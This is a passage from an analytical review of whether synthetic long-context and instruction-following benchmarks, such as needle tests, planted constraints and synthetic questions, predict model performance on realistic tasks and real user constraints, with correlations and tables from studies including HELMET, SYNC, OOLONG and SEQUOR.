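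However, HELMET's retrieval tasks are themselves a kind of planted test. For three of the four question sets, the researchers inserted a passage containing the answer at six evenly spaced positions among passages that a search program had found for the same question but that didn't contain the answer. For HotpotQA, they shuffled the two needed passages in with similar distractors. HELMET is therefore evidence against tests that plant an odd sentence in unrelated essays, and some evidence for tests that plant relevant text among similar text.

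In the HELMET task closest to a user's constraint, the model must cite its supporting passages at the end of each sentence. ProLong, an open model trained for long texts, scored 98.8 on recall at 128,000 tokens but only 1.4 on this task. Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.2 and 2.9, and GPT-4o scored 99.9 and 44.3. The citation score also counts whether the answer is correct, so it measures more than instruction-following. Still, nearly perfect recall did not guarantee that a model could answer in the required form.

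Most of the models tested in HELMET date from 2024, and developers have since replaced many of them. Its realistic tasks are also benchmarks with fixed questions, and none of its data comes from logs of people using the models, so it measures how well one test predicts another.

### SYNC

*SYNC* (Cao, Zou and Wang, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that some synthetic tasks can stand in for realistic ones. The study uses two kinds of artificial text. One describes a network of 10 to 20 numbered points, with the links between them scattered among sentences saying that a point doesn't link to itself. The other contains dictionaries for invented languages. The network questions require the model to list the points linked to a given one, find the shortest route between two points, or find the longest route in the network. All three questions use the same text, so any difference in scores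 comes from the question.

The researchers tested 14 models and compared their rankings with those from realistic tasks, many of which used HELMET's data. They used contexts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, leaving out contexts of 128,000 tokens and the hardest questions because most models scored near zero on them.

The shortest-route task had the highest average correlation with the realistic tasks, at 0.57. A needle test with several values to find had 0.56, and looking up an entry in a long list had 0.48. The favourable conclusion rests on comparing these figures with the realistic tasks' average correlation with one another, which was only 0.51. These synthetic tasks predicted a typical realistic task about as well as another realistic task did.

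SYNC and HELMET therefore disagree more about how high a correlation must be to count as good than about the evidence. HELMET treats average correlations below 0.8 as poor, while SYNC treats 0.57 as good compared with the alternatives. The lead of 0.57 over 0.56 is too small to be meaningful, because a single correlation of 0.57 across 14 models is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.85.

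The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for 32,000 tokens and the second for 64,000.

| Test used to rank the models | Summarising | Questions on one document | Questions on several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.54, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.59 |
| Needle test with several values | 0.67, 0.54 | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.57 |
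| Questions over retrieved documents | 0.44, 0.31 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.43, 0.33 |

Retrieval questions were the best predictor in HELMET, but they were the worst of these three tests at predicting how well models summarise. A puzzle about routes through a network predicted summarising very well and was mediocre for the other tasks. No one has convincingly explained why route-finding and summarising should be related, and with 14 models some of the pattern may be luck. Still, someone who relied on a single test for every purpose would often have picked the wrong model. Cao and colleagues themselves warn against choosing models on SYNC alone.

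### Newer comparisons

The strongest result in favour of planted tests comes from Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*. They inserted markers into unrelated documents, each with a small question attached, and asked models to find certain markers and answer their questions. They ranked 11 open models this way and compared that ranking with one based on the models' average scores on three realistic benchmarks. The rank correlation (ρ) was 0.95 for simple retrieval, 0.94 when similar or conflicting markers were present, and 0.77 when the model had to work out which documents contained which markers.

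These figures are much higher than HELMET's, partly because of the study's design. The best model scored only 74% on simple retrieval, so the scores weren't bunched near the maximum. The researchers also averaged the realistic scores before ranking the models, which reduces the effect of any one benchmark's quirks. HELMET and SYNC calculated a correlation for each realistic task and then averaged the correlations, which usually gives a lower number. The high correlation that Yang and colleagues found between LongBioBench and HELMET is also based on overall scores.

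Not every synthetic test did well in Xiao and colleagues' comparison. The synthetic half of the benchmark *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) had a correlation of only 0.17 with the realistic average. OOLONG also has a realistic half, which allows a more direct comparison. In the synthetic half, models count and compare hundreds of short items, such as text messages that may be spam. In the realistic half, they answer similar questions about transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, and the researchers check the answers against statistics that fans compiled by hand. Neither half contains a planted constraint.

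Bertsch and colleagues published scores on both halves for 20 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The rank correlation between the halves is 0.77. More than half of the disagreement comes from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which often ran out of tokens on the synthetic half before answering. Without them, the correlation is 0.91. Excluding them is reasonable because the cause is known and barely affected the transcripts, though dropping models because they disagree would not normally be justified.

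GPT-5.2 also ranked lower than its accuracy would suggest because it left many questions unanswered. On synthetic inputs of 256,000 tokens, it attempted only 32% of the questions, often calling the task impossible, while GPT-5 attempted 83%. When the models did answer, GPT-5.2 was right more often (52.8% against 44.5%). As with Claude 2.1 in the sandwich test, a model's ranking can depend on its willingness to answer as well as its ability.

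### General ability as the explanation

The models in Xiao and colleagues' study had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and their scores on simple retrieval ranged from 5% to 74%. These scores vary so widely that differences in general ability may explain much of the agreement between the rankings.

A partial correlation removes the effect of a third quantity. If x is the planted score, y is the realistic score and g is general ability, then

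ρ(x,y without g) = (ρxy − ρxg × ρyg) / √((1 − ρxg²)(1 − ρyg²))

Suppose the planted and realistic scores have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between them is (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05. The original 0.8 would then give no information about long contexts beyond what a general test already gives.

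Some evidence suggests that this happens. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, ranked four models by their average scores on RULER and found the same order as on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. On their own benchmark, another set of four models also came out in the same order on short and long texts. Four models would match by luck only one time in 24, although the models in each set differed a great deal in size. The researchers then measured each model's relative change from short texts to long ones:

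LongScore = (long-text score − short-text score) / short-text score

By LongScore, Qwen2.5-14B fell from first place to last and Llama 3.1 8B rose from third to first. Llama 3.2 1B came second, although it had the lowest scores on both short and long texts. LongScore is useful for finding out which models' performance drops least as texts get longer, but few people would choose a model for that reason.

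Someone who only wants the best model may not need to know why a planted test ranks models correctly. But if a short general test ranks the models in the same order, the long planted test doesn't help them choose.

Training a model on planted tasks offers a better check, because it compares the model with an earlier version of itself, so differences in model size can't explain a gain. Xiao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-distill-32B on about 4,000 of their planted tasks, and its average on six long-context benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 54.0%. But some of those benchmarks are also synthetic, and practice at reasoning may have helped in ways unrelated to context length.

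### Comparing models of similar strength

People usually choose from a shortlist of strong models, so agreement within that group matters more than agreement across all models. The table shows both, as correlations calculated from the published scores. The stronger group in HELMET is every model with a recall score of at least 90, and in OOLONG it is the ten models with the highest overall averages.

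| Scores compared | All listed models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Yen and colleagues: recall and questions on long documents | 0.55 (22 models) | −0.20 (9 models) |
| Yen and colleagues: recall and answers with citations | 0.55 (22 models) | 0.10 (9 models) |
| Bertsch and colleagues: synthetic half and realistic half | 0.77 (20 models) | 0.61 (10 models) |

Agreement falls in every row, and in HELMET it disappears. Selecting models with high recall causes some of the fall, because their recall scores differ too little to rank them well. Nine models are also too few to distinguish −0.20 from a moderate positive correlation. But a company choosing from a shortlist of strong models would also see little difference in recall, and HELMET's recall scores would have been almost no help.

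Versions of one model allow even closer comparisons. In *CoPE*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Llama 3 8B on the same data. The versions differ only in how they represent each token's position. RoPE is the standard method, HardClip removes the slowest-changing parts of the position signal, and CoPE fades them out gradually. These are their scores at 64,000 tokens.

| Version | Basic needle | Needle among distractors | Summarising | Questions on long documents |
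|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.7 | 96.0 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| HardClip | 99.3 | 89.3 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| CoPE | 99.7 | 99.7 | 30.9 | 15.1 |

At 64,000 tokens, the basic needle test can't separate the versions, although CoPE scores more than four times as high as HardClip at summarising. The researchers conclude that synthetic tasks are poor proxies for real ones. But in their results, the harder needle test ranks the three versions in the same order as summarising does, and CoPE also comes first on the question task. At 256,000 tokens, where the basic needle test is no longer too easy, it also ranks the versions as summarising does. This evidence is limited because it covers only three versions, and at 128,000 tokens the harder needle test wrongly puts HardClip first. Still, much of the failure at 64,000 tokens comes from the basic test being too easy, which a harder planted test can partly fix.

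Planted tests may also be more reliable for tuning one system than for choosing between models. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) ranks systems that search documents before answering, once on synthetic questions and once on human-written ones. The two rankings mostly agreed when the systems used the same language model with different search settings, but were inconsistent when the language models differed. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions, which may have favoured its own style. The agreement on search settings may also have been easy to achieve, since giving the model more text generally raised scores on both sets of questions.

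Wang and colleagues' compaction experiments allow a small comparison between planted and natural constraints. Their six methods rank similarly by how many planted constraints survived in the research runs and how many natural ones survived in the coding runs (ρ = 0.81). Both rankings put the two cruder methods, deleting individual words and keeping only the last five turns, at the bottom. Among the other four, in which a language model writes a summary, ρ is only 0.4. Both rankings put gpt-oss with OpenClaw's prompt first, but gpt-oss with Anthropic's prompt drops from second on planted constraints to fourth on natural ones. The four kept similar shares of the natural constraints, so a different sample could easily have changed their order.

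## Do the effects of position and emphasis match?

A developer who wants a model to keep following an instruction can place it later in the conversation, repeat it or call it important. Planted tests can vary each of these separately. Researchers found that placing a fact in certain positions gave an advantage in a planted test, but that this advantage almost disappeared in a realistic system. The evidence on instructions comes almost entirely from planted tests.

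### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and a search program chose the others for their similarity to the question. Using 2,655 questions, the researchers varied the answer passage's position in the list and measured how often each model answered correctly. These are the results for two models with 20 passages.

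| Position of the answer passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was high when the answer came at the start, low when it came in the middle, and higher again when it came at the end. With the answer in the tenth passage, the model did no better than with no passages at all, when it answered 56.1% of the questions from memory. But Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about four points, so even in 2023 the size of the effect depended heavily on the model.

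The researchers also tried putting the question both before and after the material as a remedy. This made performance nearly perfect on a synthetic task, looking up random identifiers in a long list, but changed the curve very little on the Wikipedia passages. Someone who had tested the remedy only on the synthetic task would have greatly overestimated how much it helps on the passages.

Developers have since replaced these models, and the curve has changed shape. Yen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the answer was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start, although some, such as Llama 3, still did better with the start. A developer who put important facts first because of the 2023 curve would therefore often have put them in the worst place.

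### Moving passages in a working search system

Liu and colleagues' test always included exactly one passage with the answer. In a working retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, a search program fetches the passages, and it may find several that contain the answer or none, along with others that mislead the model. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of position both in a controlled test and with the passages that search programs returned.

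They began by measuring how misleading each irrelevant passage was. They showed a model the question and one passage, and told it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is

DE = 1 − P(the model declines)

A hard distractor was a passage with a DE above 0.8, and a weak distractor was one with a DE below 0.2. A hard distractor might give the right kind of answer, such as a date, but for the wrong event.

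In the controlled test, Qwen 2.5 7B received five passages, one of them relevant. The table shows its accuracy as the researchers moved the relevant one.

| Other passages | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| One hard distractor, in 3rd place | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| One hard distractor, in 5th place | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

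The first row has the familiar U shape, but it is shallow. Position changed accuracy by up to about 5 percentage points across the controlled tests.

The researchers then gave four models the top five passages from a search, in several orders. One order put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where a relevant passage had helped most in the controlled test. Another put them where a misleading passage does the least harm. These are the results with the strongest search program.

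| Model | Search order | Reversed | Random | Highest-ranked where they help most | Highest-ranked where they mislead least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

No order was significantly better than shuffling the passages at random. The largest gain over shuffling was 1.3 points, and 1,500 questions may be too few to detect a gain of about that size. Still, 1.3 points is much less than the 5 points a developer might have expected based on the controlled test.

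Cuconasu and colleagues explain this as two opposing effects that cancel out. A position that increases a model's attention to a relevant passage also increases its attention to a misleading one. In the controlled setting, hard distractors had a distracting effect of 36–44% at the start or end of the list and 28–34% in the middle. Search programs tend to rank both relevant passages and hard distractors highly because both resemble the question. With the search programs that match passages by meaning, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results. Moving the highest-ranked passages to the best positions therefore helps on some questions and hurts on others.

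In the controlled tests, Qwen answered 76.7% of questions correctly when the relevant passage was last and a hard distractor was third, and 71.6% when the two were swapped. Position therefore still made a difference of about 5 points when a misleading passage was present. A system that can't tell the relevant passage from the distractor will use the better order on some questions and the worse one on others, so its average will be close to what shuffling gives.

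This limits how far the result carries over to constraints. An agent's developer often knows which sentence is the constraint and can move it without also moving misleading text. When Wang and colleagues put the constraint after the summary, immediately before the probe, compliance rose above 90%. Cancellation seems more likely when a conversation contains conflicting instructions, such as an old rule and the user's later correction, and a program has to guess which one still applies.

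### Instructions that come later in the conversation

When Wang and colleagues planted constraints in the user's first, middle or latest message, most of the compaction methods kept them more often the later they came. Constraints in the middle were kept more often than those at the start, so the results did not form a U shape. The table shows how often gpt-oss with OpenClaw's prompt retained a constraint in the agent records.

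| Message containing the constraint | 100,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 59% |
| Middle | 57% | 70% |
| Latest | 80% | 81% |

Moving the constraint from the first message to the latest more than doubled retention. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the constraint being closer to the summarising instruction, which comes right after the conversation. A constraint in the first message may be 100,000 tokens away from that instruction.

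They tested this explanation by halving the context. This moved a constraint in the first message about 50,000 tokens closer to the summarising instruction, one in the middle about 25,000 tokens closer, and one in the latest message hardly at all. Retention rose by 23, 13 and 1 points respectively, roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Retention was also nearly the same, at 57% and 59%, for a constraint in the middle of the longer context and one at the start of the shorter context, which are both about 50,000 tokens from the end.

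Distance from the end predicts retention well for this model and prompt, but closeness to the summarising instruction may not be the cause. The latest message usually contains the task the agent is working on, so a good summary would describe it in full. A constraint from further back also has more requests after it, and the summariser may treat it as part of a finished task. Halving the context reduces both the distance and the number of later requests, so it can't separate these explanations. Putting the summarising instruction before the conversation would help separate them, because it would reverse the distances without changing which task is current.

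Wang and colleagues write that the pattern does not hold for the agent records, and attribute this to the many tool calls in them. Given the figures above, this exception can't apply to every method. It probably applies to the method that keeps only the last five turns. In the chats, this method always keeps a constraint from the latest user message. The agent records have about 120 turns but only nine user messages, so the latest one can easily fall outside the last five turns. LLMLingua-2 retained almost nothing wherever the constraint was.

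These results cover only some kinds of session. The research runs each contain only one user message, so constraints can't be planted in a later one. The natural constraints in SWE-Natural and the three rules in the ProgramBench runs that Salle and colleagues studied also come from a single user message at the start of the run. This natural and task-based evidence therefore can't show whether stating a constraint later would have kept the model from breaking it.

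### Turns since the user stated the constraint

Position might matter much less when there is no compaction and the conversation is short. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, reported no decline. They built 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns, each with one to three of IFBench's checkable constraints. A language model reworded each constraint to fit naturally into a user's message. The 14 models they tested wrote only the final reply, and a program checked whether it satisfied every constraint.

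Models followed constraints from the opening message about as often as those from just before the final reply. Longer conversations weren't harder either. For each additional turn, the share of models that solved a task rose by 0.53 percentage points (standard error 0.46, 95% interval about −0.4 to +1.4). A ten-turn conversation is therefore unlikely to be more than about 2 points harder than a four-turn one. Tasks with more constraints were harder. On average, models solved 33.4% of the tasks with one constraint and 12.5% of those with three.

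Some features of the benchmark could hide an effect of distance. The first constraint is always in the opening message, so the number of turns since the user stated it always equals the length of the conversation, and the two effects can't be fully separated. The researchers also kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. If distance had made some tasks too hard for those models, this filter would have removed them. The researchers then selected tasks so that every conversation length was equally common, which would have hidden any shortage of long ones. The models also didn't write the earlier replies in the conversations. In the published example, those replies already follow the constraints, so the model can copy their pattern as well as use the original instruction.

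In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) found a clear decline over a similar number of turns. Llama 3.1 8B followed 88.7% of the rules in force at its first reply, but only 65.3% at its eighth. In their scripted conversations, the user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules. In half of the conversations, the user also asks about something unrelated before returning to the task. The model has to continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes. Any of these differences, or the choice of a small model from 2024, could explain why Varshney and Yadav found a decline and Xu and colleagues didn't.

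Xu and colleagues don't claim that their result holds for much longer conversations, and they cite *SEQUOR* (2026), which found that accuracy fell over 50 turns. All their prompts fit within about 32,000 tokens, a third of the length Wang and colleagues usually tested. The two findings are compatible, since position may make little difference to a good model over a few turns of ordinary chat but can determine whether the model retains the constraint over 100,000 tokens and a compaction.

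### Calling a constraint important

Wang and colleagues also tested two phrases that a user might add to a constraint. "This is an important constraint" stresses it, and "For the rest of this session" specifies how long it applies. They planted each constraint in the first message with neither phrase, one or both. The table shows retention in the agent records.

| Compaction method | Neither | "Important" | "Rest of this session" | Both |
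|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Anthropic's prompt | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss, Anthropic's prompt | 9.1% | 22.0% | 18.5% | 24.1% |
| gpt-oss, OpenClaw's prompt | 24.4% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 37.1% |

Either phrase helps, but using both helps only slightly more than using one. For gpt-oss with Anthropic's prompt, one phrase alone adds 12.9 points and the other adds 9.4. Together they add 15 points, compared with the roughly 22 expected if their effects were independent. This may be because both phrases give the summariser the same information, that the sentence is a standing rule and not part of the current task.

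The effect has the same direction in all three rows, but its size varies. With both phrases, retention for gpt-oss rises by 15.0 points with Anthropic's prompt and 12.7 points with OpenClaw's. For Qwen3, it rises by 1.6 points. Relative to its starting level, retention for gpt-oss rises to 2.6 times as much with Anthropic's prompt and 1.5 times as much with OpenClaw's. Because the effect varies this much between two prompts for the same model, a developer shouldn't expect a published figure to hold for a different product.

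Wording also affected retention less than position did. With gpt-oss and OpenClaw's prompt, stressing the constraint raised retention by about 14 points, while moving it from the first message to the latest raised it by 44. In the chats, retention also rose quickly as the researchers repeated the constraint up to 10 times, and levelled off by about 30 repetitions. Those chats have 257 user messages on average, so ten repetitions means repeating the constraint about once every 26 messages, which few people would do.

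The constraints in Wang and colleagues' main results include "For the rest of this session", which makes them more helpful than a bare instruction, but not "important". Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" has neither phrase, though "until" does set how long it applies. For gpt-oss with Anthropic's prompt, the main figure for agent records is 18.5%, and a user who gave the bare instruction would do only about half as well, at 9.1%. In this respect, the planted constraints make models look better than they are.

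### The same rules in different words

A test that always uses the same sentences may measure only how well a model handles those sentences. Varshney and Yadav checked for this by writing new phrasings for their rules, along with new tasks. They compared three systems: Llama 3.1 8B without further training, the same model with a list of the rules currently in force added to every request, and StateWise, a version of the model they trained to keep track of changing rules. A program compiled the list from the script, so it was always correct. The table shows the share of conversations in which each system followed every rule in force and never acted on one that the user had withdrawn.

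| System | Standard wording, rule types from training | Standard wording, a third of rule types new | New wording and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.5% | 29.0% | 24.3% |
| Untrained model with a list of rules | 46.2% | 39.0% | 40.3% |
| StateWise | 55.4% | 37.0% | 34.0% |

In the test closest to its training, StateWise beat the list by 9 points. With some unfamiliar rule types, the two were about equal, and with new wording the list was 6 points ahead. A developer who had relied on the first test would have picked StateWise, the weaker option for new wording.

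New rule types hurt StateWise more than new wording did, though. It lost 18 points when some rule types were new and only 3 more in the reworded test. The untrained model followed 80.9% of the rules in force in the reworded test, about the same as its 79.5% in the first test. This suggests that ordinary rewording does little harm to a model that hasn't practised the standard phrases. However, Varshney and Yadav wrote the new phrasings themselves, and they point out that real users' wording is more varied.

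They also found that one kind of emphasis backfired. When the list included withdrawn rules under a heading that told the model not to follow them, the model acted on 38.0% of the withdrawn rules it could have broken, compared with 14.8% when the list left them out. Naming a forbidden behaviour seems to have made this small model more likely to produce it. The finding concerns formatting rules such as writing without commas, and nothing in Wang and colleagues' results suggests that stressing a constraint makes a summary more likely to lose it. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that mentioning a rule more prominently always helps.

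### Where and how users state their requirements

Evaluators often plant items at evenly spaced positions, as Yen and colleagues did, and average the results. This gives the right overall rate only if users spread their constraints evenly too. If w is the share of constraints that users state at a given position and r is the retention rate there, then

overall retention = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

In the agent records, the rates are 36% for constraints in the first message, 57% for those in the middle and 80% for those in the latest. If constraints are split equally among the three positions, the overall rate is 58%. If users instead state 80% of their constraints in the first message, 15% in the middle and 5% in the latest, the overall rate is 41%. A planted test that splits constraints equally could therefore be right at every position and still give a misleading average.

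The best available evidence on the real shares comes from *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which analysed 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public collection. It used simple keyword rules to detect nine kinds of content, including budgets, locations, required features, corrections and requests for comparison. In conversations where the user added a new kind after the first message, the first addition came in the second message about 58% of the time. It had come by the third message in 77% of these commercial conversations and 85% of these PRISM conversations.

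Users therefore often add requirements after the opening message, but fairly early, and they tend not to repeat them. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those from PRISM, the final message left out at least one kind of content that the user had mentioned earlier.

However, these conversations are much shorter than the ones that need compaction. Only 28% of the commercial ones and 17% of those from PRISM had five or more user messages, and in a conversation with two messages, any addition has to come in the second. Users kept adding content in the longer ones. In commercial conversations with five or more messages, the first message covered every kind of content the user would mention in only 15.7% of cases, and the first five messages did in 71.1%. Many of the nine kinds aren't constraints, and a keyword rule can't detect whether the user means a budget to apply to later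 requests. Tannenbaum also works for Aiso, a company in the AI-search business, and argues that such businesses should measure whole sessions instead of single prompts.

In a session long enough for compaction, a constraint from the second or third message would still be close to the start. If users of agents behave like the people in these conversations, planting constraints in the first message approximates real use better than spacing them evenly. But people who supervise an agent for hours may well add rules when they see it do something wrong, which could be at any point. Tannenbaum's data can't show how often that happens.

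How users word their constraints is even less certain. The templates in *SEQUOR* include "Throughout the following conversation, always follow this constraint", which makes clear how long the rule applies. People are often less formal. Of the 126 natural constraints that Wang and colleagues took from GitHub, 22 came from paragraphs with words such as "prefer", "ideally" or "if possible". The researchers searched for those words, so the count doesn't measure how common soft wording is, but it does show that real constraints can be much weaker in tone than the planted ones.

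A developer who relies only on logs may also misjudge whether emphasis works. People probably write "this is important" more often after an agent has ignored them, or on tasks that agents often get wrong. Emphasised constraints could then fail more often than others in a log even if the emphasis helped every time. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the wording themselves, so their planted test is better evidence that emphasis helps than a simple comparison in a log. To find out how much emphasis helps real users, a developer could add the phrase to a random half of users' own constraints before compaction and compare how many survive with and without it.

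## Do planted constraints resemble the ones users give?

A planted constraint can be realistically placed and worded and still require something users rarely want. Chatbot users mostly constrain the content of an answer, but many tests plant constraints on its form because a program can check them. Some researchers have narrowed this gap by taking constraints from real chats, but they had to discard many typical ones to get a set they could use in a test.

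### What people ask chatbots for

*WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,523 requests from real users, with 24,731 constraints in total. The requests come from a public set of a million conversations that people had with chatbots in 2023, on a demonstration site and on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. The researchers took the first message of each conversation and removed messages that were toxic, about code or not in English. They used a language model to estimate how likely each remaining message was to ask for a text with constraints, and kept the most likely ones. Another model then split each request into its constraints. One user, for example, asked for a 16-line poem about a nervous puppy, with a mention of its black spots and at least two lines of dialogue from its new family.

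The dataset has eight classes of constraint.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Mention the puppy's black spots |
| Focus or emphasis | Consider character, and not only schooling, as a cause of low confidence |
| Style and tone | Be professional and encouraging |
| Format and structure | Give each restaurant's name, then its description |
| Length | Write 16 lines |
| Persona and role | Act as a yoga coach |
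| Quality | Make sure the answer isn't biased |
| Editing | Change 75% of the words |

The first two classes, both about content, are the most common, and editing is the rarest. Content constraints often make sense for only one request. An evaluator can't plant "mention the puppy's black spots" in a conversation about tax, so planted tests tend to use rules that fit almost any answer.

IFEval, the benchmark with 25 constraint templates, goes furthest in using constraints that few users would care about. One of its prompts asks for an email inviting people to a meeting, with at least 500 words, the words "correlated" and "experiencing", and no commas. Other prompts set how often a certain letter must appear.

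Users sometimes make equally odd requests, though. *SEQUOR* reports that, in the same million conversations, people told a chatbot not to use the word "and", to use no word longer than nine letters, and to replace every "c" with a "b". Some visitors to a site for comparing models were probably testing them. IFEval's main fault is therefore that it consists entirely of rules that make up a small part of what people ask for.

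Lior and colleagues tested 14 models, using an LLM judge to check each constraint. The best models satisfied every constraint in about 70% of the requests. Length constraints were the hardest, followed by format. Most of the failures they examined involved length, particularly requests for an exact number of words or syllables. Some of those may be scoring errors, because language models count poorly and the judge is also a language model. IFEval avoids this problem by counting with programs, but a minimum of 500 words is much easier to meet than a request for exactly 300, so a high IFEval score for length may not carry over to users' requests.

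Despite these differences, the two benchmarks rank models almost identically. Lior and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's tau,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. For IFEval, τ was 0.9, so the two agreed on about 95% of pairs. But τ was 0.96 for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that contains no users' constraints at all. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and general ability could easily account for both figures. The researchers also found that the ranking changes with the class of constraint, so a test of length limits may pick the wrong model for someone who cares about tone.

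The dataset is a poor guide to instructions like Yue's. Every constraint in it comes from an opening message and applies to the reply that follows, and none governs what an agent may do. In SWE-chat's coding sessions, where people supervise agents, about one in seven constraints concerned how the agent should work.

### Real constraints in simulated conversations

*SEQUOR* plants natural constraints in simulated conversations. Its researchers used a language model to extract the constraints from the same million conversations. They left out content constraints, partly because few of those apply to more than one topic. They also removed near-duplicates and put the rest through three filters. For each filter, they paired every constraint with 100 tasks and used three judge models.

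| Filter | A constraint stays if | The kind of constraint it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Broad use | every judge finds that it suits at least 70% of the tasks | "Your answer must include a Python function definition" |
| Non-triviality | every judge finds that at least 70% of answers break it when nobody has asked for it | "Answer in proper English" |
| Agreement | all three judges reach the same verdict on at least 70% of answers | "Write a creative response" |

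This left 1,446 constraints, including "All responses must be snarky", "Don't use any pronouns" and "Write 2 paragraphs".

A user did write something like each of these, but the collection isn't typical of what users write. The broad-use filter and the exclusion of content constraints remove the two most common classes in Lior and colleagues' data. The agreement filter removes many requests about quality, which matter to users even when judges can't agree on them. Removing near-duplicates means that a word limit requested by thousands of people may count only once, the same as a request to talk like one character from the video game series *Danganronpa*.

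The non-triviality filter makes failures more visible. Suppose that a model forgets half of its constraints and satisfies 95% of those it remembers. If it would satisfy 20% of the forgotten ones out of habit, its overall compliance is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5%

If the model would satisfy 70% of the constraints by habit, compliance is 82.5%. The model forgets equally often in both cases, but forgetting lowers compliance by 37.5 points in the first and 12.5 in the second. The filter is sensible for detecting forgetting, but the scores will overstate how often users notice a problem, because many of their constraints ask for what the model would have done anyway.

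*SEQUOR* also changes how long a constraint applies. A user who wrote "Write 2 paragraphs" may have meant a single answer, but the benchmark takes the user's wording and makes it a standing rule for 50 turns.

The researchers simulated 200 people from short written profiles. For each person, a language model invented a day's activities and questions the person might ask during them. For example, a travelling salesman would ask about his route in the morning and his hotel at night. No question depends on an earlier answer, which makes testing easier but is unlike most long conversations. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between the first turn and the fiftieth. An answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every constraint in force.

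| Constraints | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Three, from the start | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| One, replaced every ten turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| One at first, then a second and a third at ten-turn intervals | 65.4 | 40.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall. With a single constraint it fell 10.5 points, so it failed in 21 more of the 200 conversations at the end than at the beginning. The other models fell by between 4.5 points, for GLM-4.7-Flash, and 54.5, for the small Gemma 3 4B. The 26-point average therefore describes this set of models, ten of which are open-weight, and poorly predicts the fall of any one of them.

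The last row exaggerates the effect of time, because those conversations start with one constraint and end with three. The replacement row is more informative. Average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level each time a new constraint replaced the old one, so a long conversation doesn't by itself stop a model from following a new instruction. Accuracy then fell again, often faster than at the start.

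Some of the decline may have occurred simply because the researchers dropped the oldest messages when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, which would include a constraint from the first turn. This probably contributed to GPT-oss-120B's fall of 35.5 points, since it wrote long answers and its single-constraint conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, with a wide spread. Most of the other models had conversations of about 25,000 to 42,000 tokens, so they are less likely to have lost the constraint this way.

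### Questions that students ask and questions that a model writes

Nobody has compared a full set of planted constraints with a matching set from users. Document search offers a close parallel, because developers often have a language model write the test questions. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared model-written questions with students' own questions for a chatbot at a mathematics faculty in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. In a survey, 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

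| Measure | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share on the three commonest topics | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Pages or documents needed | 165 | 53 |
| Questions that no single page or document answers | 0% | 49% |
| Right source among the top five search results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

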